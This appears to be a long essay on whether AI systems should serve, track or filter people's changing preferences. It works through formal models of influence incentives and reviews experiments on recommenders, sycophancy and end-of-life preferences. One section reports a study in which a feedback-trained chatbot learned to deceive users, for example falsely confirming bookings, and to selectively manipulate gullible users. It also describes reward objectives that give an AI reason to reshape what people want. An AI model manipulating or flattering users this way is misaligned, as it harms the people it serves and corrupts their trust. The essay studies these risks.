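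In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts on LessWrong, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. In her view, legitimacy depends on how a change happens, whatever the person ends up valuing. In one of her examples, two people come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks going to concerts, while Elsa joins a jazz-worshipping cult that subjects her to drugs and psychological pressure. Ammann suggests that the difference is how far each of them directed the change and could have slowed or stopped it.

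Some evaluations of AI assistants already use a process standard. Under the scoring guide in *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), an assistant loses five points for directly pressuring a user to abandon a stated value, and three for steering them away by subtler means, such as unsolicited counterarguments. An assistant could therefore lose points for giving someone a good reason to think again, which is how people are supposed to improve their preferences under a result test.

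### A formal model of influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, assume that any AI that people use a lot will affect what they want, and they propose to govern this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They also assume that people have several layers of preference, from momentary wants to lasting values, which can conflict. Their model describes how a person and their surroundings change from one step to the next:

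(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Here x is the state of the world, θ the person's preferences and b their beliefs. The AI chooses an action, a, and its designers choose m, the form of the interaction, such as how a screen presents the options. Together these determine the probabilities of the world's next state and the person's next preferences and beliefs. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being over the whole sequence, but only in ways that meet five criteria.

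| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the person's layers of preference stays below a limit |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, the person does not much regret how things went |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to where they would have been under some baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences are not expected to grow |
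| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the AI is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open |

Bounded influence is the easiest criterion to try out with numbers. Let Δ(t) be the gap at time t between the preferences the AI is expected to produce and those expected under the baseline. Kanwal and Tran require that

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

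where B is a budget for the whole period and δ is meant to limit how fast the AI changes anyone.

Suppose a recommender, a program that picks videos for Mara, moves her 1.2 points a year towards the public life, beyond any change she would have undergone anyway. The gap reaches 12 points in year ten, and the yearly gaps add up to 66. If B is 60 and δ is 5, the recommender breaks the second limit in year five and exceeds the budget in year ten. Now suppose it moves her 5 points in the first week and then holds her there. The gap never exceeds 5 and the ten-year total is 50, so the recommender passes, although it changed her far more abruptly. As written, the second limit restricts the size of the gap, not the speed of change. To restrict speed, it would have to cap how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

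The baseline is harder to choose. It might be what would happen with minimal intervention, much as in the "natural shifts" objective of Carroll and colleagues, or, for a teaching program, what a human tutor would bring about. Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline without intervention is inadequate if people's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. Such a baseline would protect the resignation of a woman who had given up on public life because it was closed to her. Kanwal and Tran call their criteria normative choices that are "not uniquely correct", and leave others to set the limits.

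### Three ways Mara might change

Mara's original change involved no new facts and had no stated cause, so we can supply different causes for it. A filter only determines whether her later ratings count, and the builder still has to decide how much weight to give them. Suppose the ratings get a weight of 0.75 if they pass the filter, the same as when every year of her life counted equally, and zero if they fail. She then gets the public life if they pass and the quiet life if they fail.

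Suppose first that she changes through new experience. She agrees to run a relief committee after a flood and discovers that she loves being needed. Her new preference passes the result test if knowing what the work is like would lead her to want the same thing today. It also passes a process test, because she took the job freely and could have left. But she might have spent a winter alone in the mountains instead and come to love solitude. If what she wants in the end depends on which experience comes first, the result test gives no single answer, which Yudkowsky calls spread.

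The tests give different results for gradual drift. Over ten years Mara tires of evenings at home, and she couldn't say when it began. No amount of information would give her a taste for public life today, so her later preference fails the result test. Yet in ten years a fully informed Mara would still want that life. Her preference fails only because the test starts from her younger self. Gradual drift does better on process tests, because nobody has interfered with her. The good assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe also lets people's values change in this way, though Mara's change might fail a strict reading of Ammann's standard because she never directed it.

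Finally, suppose the recommender's owner sells courses in public speaking. The recommender shows Mara true stories about admired public figures because people who watch them buy more courses. When she learns why she saw those videos, she might lose her new ambition, which would then fail the result test, or she might not mind and keep it. The process test doesn't depend on her reaction. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) describes manipulation as a deliberate change that an outside party makes to someone's preferences without their permission, even if the person knows about it. On that account, a notice explaining how the recommender works would not be enough to prevent manipulation. Ammann considers a similar case, in which a recommender makes someone love jazz, and finds it neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

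| Cause | Result test | Process test |
|---|---|---|
| New experience | Public life, if she would want it today on knowing what it is like | Public life |
| Gradual drift | Quiet life | Public life, on most standards |
| Recommender | Public life only if her ambition would survive learning its cause | Quiet life, if this counts as manipulation |

To apply a process test, the AI has to identify what caused the preference to change, and it can't do that from the ratings alone. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises the same difficulty about people's changing judgments on who should get a kidney.

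The last case also shows a drawback of ignoring preferences that fail. If the AI sets aside the ambition that the company gave her, Mara will live quietly for years while wanting something else, a second harm from what the company did, and the company will keep its money. Process standards are more convincing as limits on what an AI or a company may do to people, which is how Ammann and Kanwal and Tran mainly use them. Still, an AI that always served planted wishes would reward whoever planted them. If the company wanted more people in public posts, it could get the AI's help by planting that ambition in Mara. A builder might therefore discount her new wish when someone else would gain if the AI served it, and otherwise accept it.

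### Whose standard is it?

Somebody has to decide, at some particular time, what counts as knowing more, reflecting well or being free from manipulation. In 399 BC an Athenian jury condemned Socrates to death, partly for corrupting the young. If the Athenians had written that jury's standard into their AI, it would have treated philosophy as a form of manipulation and screened out much of what might have improved their values. Arbital says such a standard is needed because a list of everything that changes people's minds might include spinning patterns that hack the brain. It would distinguish valid arguments from these patterns by conditions that "we would endorse", but for the Athenians' AI, "we" would mean the Athenians.

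A reader raised a version of this objection with Yudkowsky, asking whether the goals of a few unusually wise people might be better than everyone's. He replied that an AI can find out what "wiser" means only from people's own judgment of wisdom. He explained that nobody can ask how they would define a made-up word like "flongy" if they were flongier. But people as they are now can ask how they would define wisdom if they knew more, and then ask the wiser people they would become to define it again, with each round starting from the last.

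This stops the regress, because people don't need a standard for choosing their first standard, but the result still depends on the date from which that first standard is taken. The Athenians could revise the jury's verdict on philosophy only if their first standard allowed enough argument for them to begin. Yudkowsky grants that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, and says he doesn't mind as long as each is a nice place to live, but someone must still judge what is nice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have society negotiate the standards for AI assistants, and people could renegotiate them as they changed. That avoids fixing a date, but an AI that influences people could then influence the standards meant to restrain it.

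When the filtering view takes the form of extrapolated volition as a moral theory, it is close to the present-preference view with better information. Arbital identifies what is right, for each person at a given moment, with the result of extrapolating the mind they have at that moment, so taking a pill that makes you want to murder does not make murder right. This resembles the deliberative version of Parfit's present-aim theory, and it gives Mara's later self no authority of her own. If a builder used such corrected preferences as an AI's objective, that objective would be what Carroll and colleagues call "privileged".

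Process tests can collapse in the same way. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) discusses "preference-change preferences", people's wishes about how their preferences should change. Many people, for example, welcome learning and object to manipulation. If the AI filters changes by Mara's wishes of this kind, it is simply applying her conditional deference. Asking for her approval afterwards does not help, because thorough enough manipulation would produce the approval too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for harmful influence in real conversations with AI, counts a shift in values as a distortion if the user does not endorse it or if it conflicts with their authentic values. The second condition is useful because manipulation can produce endorsement, but it requires someone to decide which values are authentic.

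### Standards that need nobody's endorsement

A defender can reply that some standards hold whether or not anybody endorses them, and the absence of deception is the best candidate. Suppose the recommender lies, and Mara comes to want a public life because she believes that politicians work short hours and that everyone likes them. The AI cannot give her that life because it doesn't exist, and the real one would leave her as disappointed as Fred with box A. This is true whatever she values at either date, even if she has no objection to lying. Anyone who wants an AI to satisfy preferences therefore has a reason not to let it treat her mistaken wish as a reliable guide, and that reason doesn't depend on when the builder writes the rule.

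People sometimes agree to be deceived, as when they tell their friends they would love a surprise party. Consent can excuse a deception, but it doesn't follow that other deceptions are wrong because they lack consent. The philosopher Ben Colburn gives a related objection to hidden influence, which is that it interferes with a person's autonomy. It can do so even if the person never finds out and would not complain.

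Standards of this sort settle only a few cases. The stories the recommender showed Mara were true, and drift involves no deceiver. To judge those changes, a builder has to decide how much influence is too much, or whether a change that nobody reflected on deserves less weight. The Athenian jury would have answered differently from most people today, and neither answer follows from the aim of satisfying preferences. For these cases, the builder must either go by what people now want or make a moral judgment about which changes are good.

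## Which rules give an AI a reason to change what people want

DanielLC pointed out in 2007 that an AI that gets credit for satisfying preferences may find it easier to change what people want than to change the world. Whether it has any reason to do so depends on how its builder writes the objective, and the four views differ most on this point.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues start from the standard model of an AI that makes a series of decisions. At each step the AI acts, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores what happened. The AI tries to collect as much reward as it can over a fixed number of steps, H, which engineers call its horizon. In the standard model the reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues make it depend on the person's state of mind, θ, and let the AI's actions alter θ as well as the world:

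(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) ~ T( · | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Here s is the state of the world, a is the AI's action, and T gives the probabilities of what happens next. Each state of mind has its own scores for every action, including actions the AI might take when the person is in a different one. So the model can include Bob's opinion today of hearing conspiracy theories later, once he believes them.

| | AI shows Bob conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
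|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is | −100 | 10 |
| Bob once influenced | 100 | −100 |

If the AI shows Bob a conspiracy theory, he is a believer at the next step, but he goes back to his ordinary self if it does nothing. Suppose the AI maximises the real-time reward, in which Bob scores each step according to his state of mind at that step. The first conspiracy theory loses 100 points, because he is still his ordinary self when he sees it, and every later one gains 100.

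| Horizon | Always show him conspiracy theories | Never show him any |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 10 steps | 800 | 100 |

The AI leaves Bob alone if it plans one or two steps ahead, but if it plans any further, it turns him into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one.

A defender of the real-time rule could accept this result, since Bob will spend most of his time delighted. The defender might add that if today's Bob really found the prospect so terrible, he should have rated it far below −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that if today's Bob may exaggerate to outweigh the later Bob, the later Bob may exaggerate too, and neither has any reason to stop.

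They also describe a case in which the two selves agree. Someone rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, they would rate being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. In both states, the person prefers to be left alone. But leaving them alone for three steps earns 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI therefore influences the person, which neither self wants, because the influenced self gives higher ratings. This is a worse problem for the tracking view than Bob's case, because the reason for following people's preferences as they change was to respect whatever they want at the time.

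### How far ahead the AI plans

Carroll and colleagues say that an AI influences someone if the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best plan for that objective influences the person. The definition includes changes that are only a side effect of the AI pursuing something else.

Their main theorem concerns the real-time reward in simple cases. There are finitely many states, nothing happens by chance, and the person has only two possible states of mind. The AI can switch the person from the original one to the other, and the switch is permanent. Write r̄ for the average reward per step in the very long run. If for some positive number ε

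r̄(some plan after the switch) − r̄(the best plan that never makes the switch) > ε

then, for any long enough horizon, the best plan makes the switch. The AI bears the cost of reaching the switch only once, but it collects the gain at every step afterwards. Bob's case doesn't quite fit the theorem, because he recovers when the AI stops, but the arithmetic is similar. Showing him the first conspiracy theory costs the AI 110 points compared with leaving him alone, and each later one gains it 90, so it comes out ahead after two more steps.

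The theorem's condition depends only on how pleased the person will be after the change. Both indoctrination and an education that leaves someone with richer tastes can meet it. An AI that maximises the real-time reward has the same kind of reason to provide either.

Stopping the AI from planning far ahead would protect Bob, but it wouldn't prevent influence that works immediately. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender can show a user ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets more clicks at first but later leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead will avoid it. But lengthening the horizon may also make it worthwhile to get users addicted, which takes longer. In one of their examples, influence is worthwhile for the AI only at horizons of six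 to fifteen steps.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A company might have its recommender pick the next video by predicting how long the user will stay that day, and regularly retrain it on the results. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are good enough, this retraining leads to the same behaviour as planning for the whole session, even though each choice looks short-sighted.

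### Eight objectives compared

No horizon is safe in every case, so Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose evaluation counts. In the table, θ₀ is the person's state of mind at the start, θₜ at step t, and θ_H at the end. The last column gives the nearest of the four views, though some matches are loose.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | Motive | Main failure | Nearest view |
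|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Sum of R(θₜ, step t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please | Tracking |
| Final | Sum of R(θ_H, step t) | People judge best in hindsight | Rewards the AI for shaping whoever will look back | None |
| Initial | Sum of R(θ₀, step t) | The AI should gain nothing by changing who judges it | Lock-in, and possible misery for later selves | Present-preference, with λ at 0 |
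| Natural shifts | Sum of R(θ, step t), averaged over the states of mind the person might have had at t without the AI | People change even without an AI | Cannot help people do better than they would have alone, and can still change them | Filtering, with a process test |
| Constrained real-time | The real-time sum, using only plans that leave θ to develop as it would without the AI | Serve current wants without influencing them | Often allows only inaction | Tracking, with a process test added |
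| Myopic | R(θₜ, step t) for the next step only | The AI cannot plan to change anyone | Clickbait, and poor planning | Tracking |
| Privileged | Sum of R(θ*, step t) | One state of mind, θ*, judges correctly | Someone has to choose θ*, and the AI can still change people | Filtering, with a result test |
| Unanimity (ParetoUD) | No sum. Every state of mind the person could reach must rate the plan at least as high as inaction, and no other such plan may be better for one without being worse for another | No self should lose from having the AI | Often allows only inaction | All-times, loosely |

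Carroll and colleagues think that some of these rules already describe common practice. Training a recommender to maximise clicks over a session is close to using the real-time objective, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. Companies usually train chatbots on the judgments of people who have already read the answer. This resembles the final objective, and it gives a chatbot a reason to win readers over with flattery or false confidence.

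The initial objective also changes if the AI replans at every step using the person's current wishes. It becomes much like Armstrong's 2010 proposal, in which the AI follows today's wishes and isn't rewarded for changing them. The risk is that if Bob happens to come to believe conspiracy theories, the AI will plan from his new wishes and keep showing them to him. Asking him again later won't help, because he will say he wants more.

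None of the eight objectives is Pettigrew's weighted average, which is the main version of the all-times view, but we can try it on Bob. Each of his selves now judges the whole course of events. Today's Bob gives every step of influence −100, the influenced Bob gives it 100, and if the AI does nothing each step is worth 10. If the influenced selves have a combined weight of w, influence wins when

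−100(1 − w) + 100w > 10

which means that w must exceed 0.55. If every step of Bob's life counts equally, w is one half over two steps and two thirds over three, so the AI converts him as soon as its horizon reaches three. Pettigrew's suggestion of giving less weight to selves with very different values could keep w below 0.55. But it would do the same to someone whose values had changed just as much for good reasons.

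### How serving the first preferences can change a person

An AI that serves only a person's original preferences can have a reason to change them. It has no reason to change Bob's, since it gains nothing from what he thinks later. But it encourages Derek, the would-be poet, because his original self rates the poet's life highly, and his dislike of writing comes with that life. Carroll and colleagues note that lowering his later score, −10 a step, by any amount would not change the AI's plan.

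In a stranger example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than his target, so the AI can get him to drink two only by making him want three, which it does by making him anxious about dehydration. This fully satisfies his original preference. But Charlie now worries, misses his new target every day, and rates his situation at −5, down from −1 before the AI intervened.

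The eight objectives also give different results in Derek's case. Under the initial, natural-shifts and myopic objectives, the AI leaves Bob alone but pushes Derek into poetry. Under the real-time objective, it converts Bob and leaves Derek alone. The final objective fails both men. Under it, the AI keeps Derek writing until the last step and then lets him stop, so he ends his life with his old ambition and approves of what he did. Only the constrained and unanimity objectives spare both men whatever the horizon, and in these two cases they do so by having the AI do nothing.

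### Why the unanimity rule so often means inaction

Under the unanimity rule, an AI may influence someone as long as none of that person's possible selves would consider the result worse than if the AI had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues propose it because people often want help changing, for example from a teacher or therapist. They imagine Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all think that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the AI may push Taylor towards either career.

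Such agreement is rare, because any possible self can veto a plan. Bob's current self vetoes the conspiracy theories, which leaves only inaction. Selves who would exist only if the AI misbehaved also have a veto. If an AI could turn Bob into a believer, every plan it considers for him has to satisfy that believer, even if the AI never turns Bob into one.

In Mara's case, the rule's outcome depends on what counts as doing nothing. If she will have the quiet life unless the AI intervenes, her present self vetoes the public life, but if the public life is the default, her later self vetoes the quiet one. Neither result has much to do with what she wants, and a builder who could choose the default would decide which life she gets.

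For many systems, it isn't clear what would count as doing nothing. A recommender, for example, has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, but admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran point out that even asking people what they want can affect the answer. People view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. An AI that only surveyed Mara about her two lives might tilt her towards one of them through its wording.

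### Whether the present-preference view escapes

A defender of the present-preference view will say that the initial objective is a caricature, because hardly anyone has a λ of 0. If Derek cares now about whether he will be miserable later, an AI that serves his present preferences will take his future misery into account and may well keep him away from poetry.

That helps Derek, but if he defers unconditionally, giving weight to whatever he comes to want, the influence incentive returns because the AI can gain by changing what he comes to want. Suppose Mara's λ is 0.5. If her preferences change as expected, the quiet life scores 6 and the public life 4. But if the AI could stop her from changing, she would still rate the quiet life 10 in ten years, and it would score 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, so the AI has a reason to keep her as she is. For Bob, λ plays the same role as w in the weighted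 average, so an AI that knows he defers unconditionally will convert him if his λ is above 0.55.

People can avoid this by attaching a condition. Mara might want her later ratings to count only as they would have developed without the AI's interference. The AI then uses 2 and 8 for her later ratings whatever it does to her, so it gains nothing by holding her back. This is the natural-shifts objective, except that Mara chose it and set its weight herself. An AI that serves her preferences as of today would gain nothing by talking her out of the condition later. On the tracking view it might, because her wishes about how she may be changed would be open to revision too.

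The condition still doesn't cover side effects. Derek's AI aimed to make him a poet, and his unhappiness was a side effect. To rule that out, Derek needs a present preference about the change itself, such as not wanting to be turned into someone who hates his life. The model can't express this directly, because a person in it scores the state of the world before and after each action, together with the action, but not the change from one state of mind to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future models let people rate such changes.

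A builder could put these wishes into the AI's overall objective, which may depend on the whole history of states of mind, but a fixed penalty for ignoring them may not be enough. Suppose Bob's λ is 0.75, so that each step of influence scores 0.25 × (−100) + 0.75 × 100 = 50, against 10 for doing nothing. If the builder adds a single penalty of 1,000 points for converting him, the extra 40 points per step make up for it after 25 steps. The builder would have to make the penalty grow with the horizon or forbid the conversion outright.

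Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples suggests that an AI needs to consider such wishes. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, but she doesn't want it to. Once she is energised, she will favour nudges, even for times when she is tired. The numbers in her table are identical to Bob's, so any formula that uses only these numbers must give the same answer for both. Yet most people would want the AI to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to get Diana off the sofa. If Diana has asked her trainer to push her and Bob has never asked for anything similar, their present wishes about being changed distinguish the two cases.

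So the present-preference view can avoid giving the AI a reason to change what people want, but only for people who have thought about how they are willing to be changed. It also has to use their preferences from one fixed date. If the builder updates the AI's record of Bob's preferences every year, each update gives the AI another chance to serve preferences it has already altered.

### Experiments on recommenders

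These arguments show what an ideal planner would do, and real systems are much less capable. Carroll and colleagues say it is still an open question whether recommenders in use have learned harmful long-term ways of influencing people.

The largest early experiments found little effect on political attitudes. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. The study ran for three months around the 2020 American election, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the sites, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. Three months may be too short to detect a slow change, and many participants had already spent years with the algorithm.

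A later experiment did find an effect. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 campaign, moving hostile partisan posts up for some and down for others. This shifted users' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The change is small, though it took only ten days. The order of a feed can therefore alter what people feel. But the researchers chose which posts to move, so the experiment doesn't show that a recommender trained to maximise clicks would learn to do this.

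### Experiments on language models

There is evidence that training itself can produce the behaviour in language models. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They repeatedly had the chatbot talk to the users, then trained it towards the answers the users had liked. The conversations started from 128,000 different openings, covering therapy-style conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky choices and political questions.

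The chatbot had been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of the settings. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and telling others that a failed booking had gone through. In the advice setting, where users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

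In another experiment on therapy conversations, only some users rewarded bad advice, and the researchers gave those users backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when such users made up 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their worst impulses while treating everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed this. Mixing in safety training helped only a little. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes the chatbot then manipulated users in subtler ways.

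The conversations lasted one or two exchanges, so the influence was very short-term, as the clickbait example would predict. But most of it exploited wishes that users already had. Only the advice setting comes close to Bob's case, and there the researchers had programmed the users to enjoy the harmful choice and give better ratings afterwards, which they admit is unrealistic. Language models played all the users. The study shows that training will produce such strategies when feedback rewards them, but it doesn't measure how often real people's feedback does so.

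A milder version of this happened with real users in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

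Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that across eleven models, AI endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own, those who talked to a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. This is the clearest evidence so far that the incentive to change what people want exists outside simulations, because the answers that changed what people were willing to do also earned higher ratings. A company that trained on those ratings would reward the change, even if it didn't mean to.

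Other experiments suggest that the influence can be strong. In a 2025 study, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time when it had basic facts about the person it was addressing. In a 2024 study, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Most people would welcome this second kind of influence, but the unanimity rule would forbid it for any believer who preferred to be left alone.

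Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite both results as grounds for modelling a whole population of people with personal assistants. In their model, each assistant keeps a picture, M, of its user's values, V, and updates it gradually. The user's values also move towards the picture, because people rely on the assistant and trust it:

change in M = ρ(V − M), and change in V due to the assistant = α(M − V)

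Suppose Mara's enthusiasm for public life has grown from 0 to 8, but her assistant still estimates it at 0. If α is 0.1 and ρ is 0.25, then in one step the assistant pulls her enthusiasm back to 7.2 while its estimate rises to 2. The pull is an assumption of the model, and nobody has measured α in real users. The assistant only follows Mara's preferences as it last estimated them, and nothing it maximises improves when she changes. A builder could therefore remove every influence incentive from its objective and it would still pull her towards its outdated estimate.

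## Whether people can judge now what their later selves will want

Under the present-preference view, Mara decides today how much her later preferences should count. To do that well, she needs some idea of how much she is likely to change. Psychologists have found that people tend to underestimate how much they will change, though they disagree about how large the error is.

### The end of history illusion

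*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, mostly through the website of a French television programme. In the main studies, participants described themselves as they were at the time, and then either as they had been ten years earlier or as they expected to be in ten years. The study compared how much change each age group predicted with how much change people ten years older remembered. For example, it compared the change that 30-year-olds expected by 40 with the change that 40-year-olds remembered since 30.

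At every age, people expected less change than the older group remembered. The standardised effect, where 0 means no gap, was 0.14 for personality, 0.19 for preferences such as favourite food and music, and 0.46 for values such as security and success. The figure for values is the most relevant to Mara, because her change is in what she cares about. The figure for preferences depends on the scoring. It was only 0.06 on the four-point scale people had used to answer, which ran from "certainly the same" to "certainly different".

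The gap might arise because older people exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this against a separate American survey that had tested 3,808 adults' personalities twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between the two tests was 0.52, where a higher number means less change. In the French sample, current personality agreed with remembered personality at almost the same level, 0.51, but with predicted personality at 0.65. People therefore seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little. But Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, pointed out that the American survey used a different personality questionnaire. The researchers also did not check values this way, although the gap was largest there.

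They then tried to show that the illusion costs people money. People said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years before. Jarrett thought the comparison unfair because the second group knew what their band had done since. They might have disliked its later albums or already seen it several times.

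Berreby, a science writer, reported a more basic objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Suppose each of Mara's five favourite things has a 40% chance of changing within ten years. Her best guess about each is that it will stay the same, so she predicts no changes, even though she should expect two in total. People ten years older will remember two on average. The study would record a gap between prediction and memory, although nobody had made a mistake. The researchers had partly answered this by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they expected to change, and they still found a gap.

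Ellenberg's point matters for an AI because not knowing which way a person will change is different from underestimating how much they will change. Suppose Mara now prefers the quiet life by 2 points, and in ten years is equally likely to prefer it by 8 or to prefer the public life by 4. On average, she will still prefer the quiet life by 2. If the AI has to choose today, it should pick the quiet life whatever her λ is. If it can wait, it can give her the public life if she turns out to want it. This uncertainty is a reason to keep her options open, but it doesn't make deference more likely to change the choice.

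### Following the same people over time

A better test is to record people's predictions and later measure how much they changed. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, did this with 155 American college students over a year and with 203 students over the four months around their graduation. Predicted change fell short of measured change by 0.72 standard deviations on average, and remembered change fell short by 0.51. The gap between prediction and memory, which the French study had mainly relied on, was only 0.18.

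The students were worst at predicting changes for the worse. Among those followed for a year, students whose personality scores fell had predicted a rise of nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, but their scores dropped by about 12. Those whose scores rose had predicted a gain of nearly 8 points and gained about 13. If Mara thinks of public life as vain and shallow, a future taste for it may be the kind of change she fails to predict.

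Some of the measured change was probably not real. Someone who gives a rating of 60 today and 65 two weeks later for no particular reason counts as having changed by 5 points, and these random differences add up when researchers ignore the direction of change. They inflate predicted change less, because people make their predictions in the same sitting as their current ratings. Molouki and colleagues used two personality questionnaires, and the one that gave more consistent answers over two weeks was the only measure in their research that did not show the usual pattern.

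Two teams have drawn opposite conclusions from the same American survey, which asked people to rate their lives from 0 to 10 and predict their rating in ten years. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, followed 2,390 adults and found that 37.7% predicted the amount of change accurately, 26.4% expected too much and 35.9% too little. They stressed that most people (64.1%) were either accurate or expected too much change, but an even larger majority (73.6%) were either accurate or expected too little.

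Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that average satisfaction had stayed level because some people's had risen while others' had fallen. When they measured how much each person's satisfaction had changed in either direction, people had underestimated the change by about 0.15 points on average. That is small for a scale of this length, and random mistakes in people's answers could account for part of it. Life satisfaction is also not a preference, since Mara could become happier with her life without wanting anything different from it.

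People seem to underestimate change in others as well. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. Respondents rated personality as changing less than nearly everything else. But in eight long-running surveys covering 166,971 people, average personality changed at least as much as things like income and self-esteem. The size of the illusion may depend on culture, since The Psychologist reports that Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura found differences between Japanese and American adults.

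Together, these studies make it likely that people underestimate how much they will change, though probably by less than the 2013 headlines suggested. Even a moderate error can change which option scores higher. Suppose Mara's λ is 0.75, and she expects to change only half as much as she really will. She then predicts that her later ratings will be 6 for the quiet life and 4 for the public one, so the quiet life scores 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7 and the public life scores 3. With the correct later ratings of 2 and 8, the public life wins by 6 to 4. The AI can correct this by using its own forecast in the formula, without changing how much Mara wants to defer to her later self.

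The λ Mara reports may also be unreliable. Someone who expects to go on wanting the same things can promise to respect their later wishes without seeming to give anything up, and may take the promise back on learning what those wishes will be. The AI should therefore tell Mara what it expects her to want later before it asks how far she wants to defer to those wishes. She might then choose a higher or lower λ than before.

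If Mara cares at all about getting what she will later want, learning that she has underestimated how much her preferences will change gives her a reason to think harder about deference and to build some into her present preferences. It doesn't show that her later preferences count in their own right. If her λ is 0, even a perfect forecast wouldn't change what she wants now. Someone who thinks she ought to care needs a moral argument like Nagel's, because evidence that people predict badly doesn't show what she ought to care about.

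### What patients want, asked twice

Medicine provides evidence about preferences that matter more than a favourite band. Patients who say in advance which treatments they would refuse are expressing now-for-then preferences. Researchers can ask the same patients again later to see whether those preferences have changed, regardless of how much authority the preferences should have.

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 24 studies with usable figures. In 17 of them, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Seriously ill patients were generally more consistent than older people without a serious illness, and wishes to refuse treatment were more stable than wishes to receive it. The studies' methods differed too much to combine their results into a single overall figure.

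*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), a review of 25 later studies with 5,711 patients, seems much less reassuring. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. But the reviewers counted anyone who changed even once, and studies that asked more often found more change.

Random variation in answers could produce that pattern on its own. Suppose patients never change their minds, but have a 10% chance of giving the opposite of their settled answer each time they are asked. After two interviews, 18% will have contradicted themselves. After seven, the most in any of the studies, 52% will have. The newer review therefore doesn't show that half of these patients came to want something different.

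Studies of particular groups give a mixed picture:

| Patients | How long researchers followed them | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| 104 people with advanced cancer | Up to three months | 68% kept the same choice between prolonging life and comfort |
| Frail older people after an acute illness | 24 weeks | 86% kept the same rating of how much being comfortable mattered, but only 61% did so for extending life |
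| Dutch people with advance directives | Six years | About 97% of those who had been through a major life event reported no change or a stronger preference |

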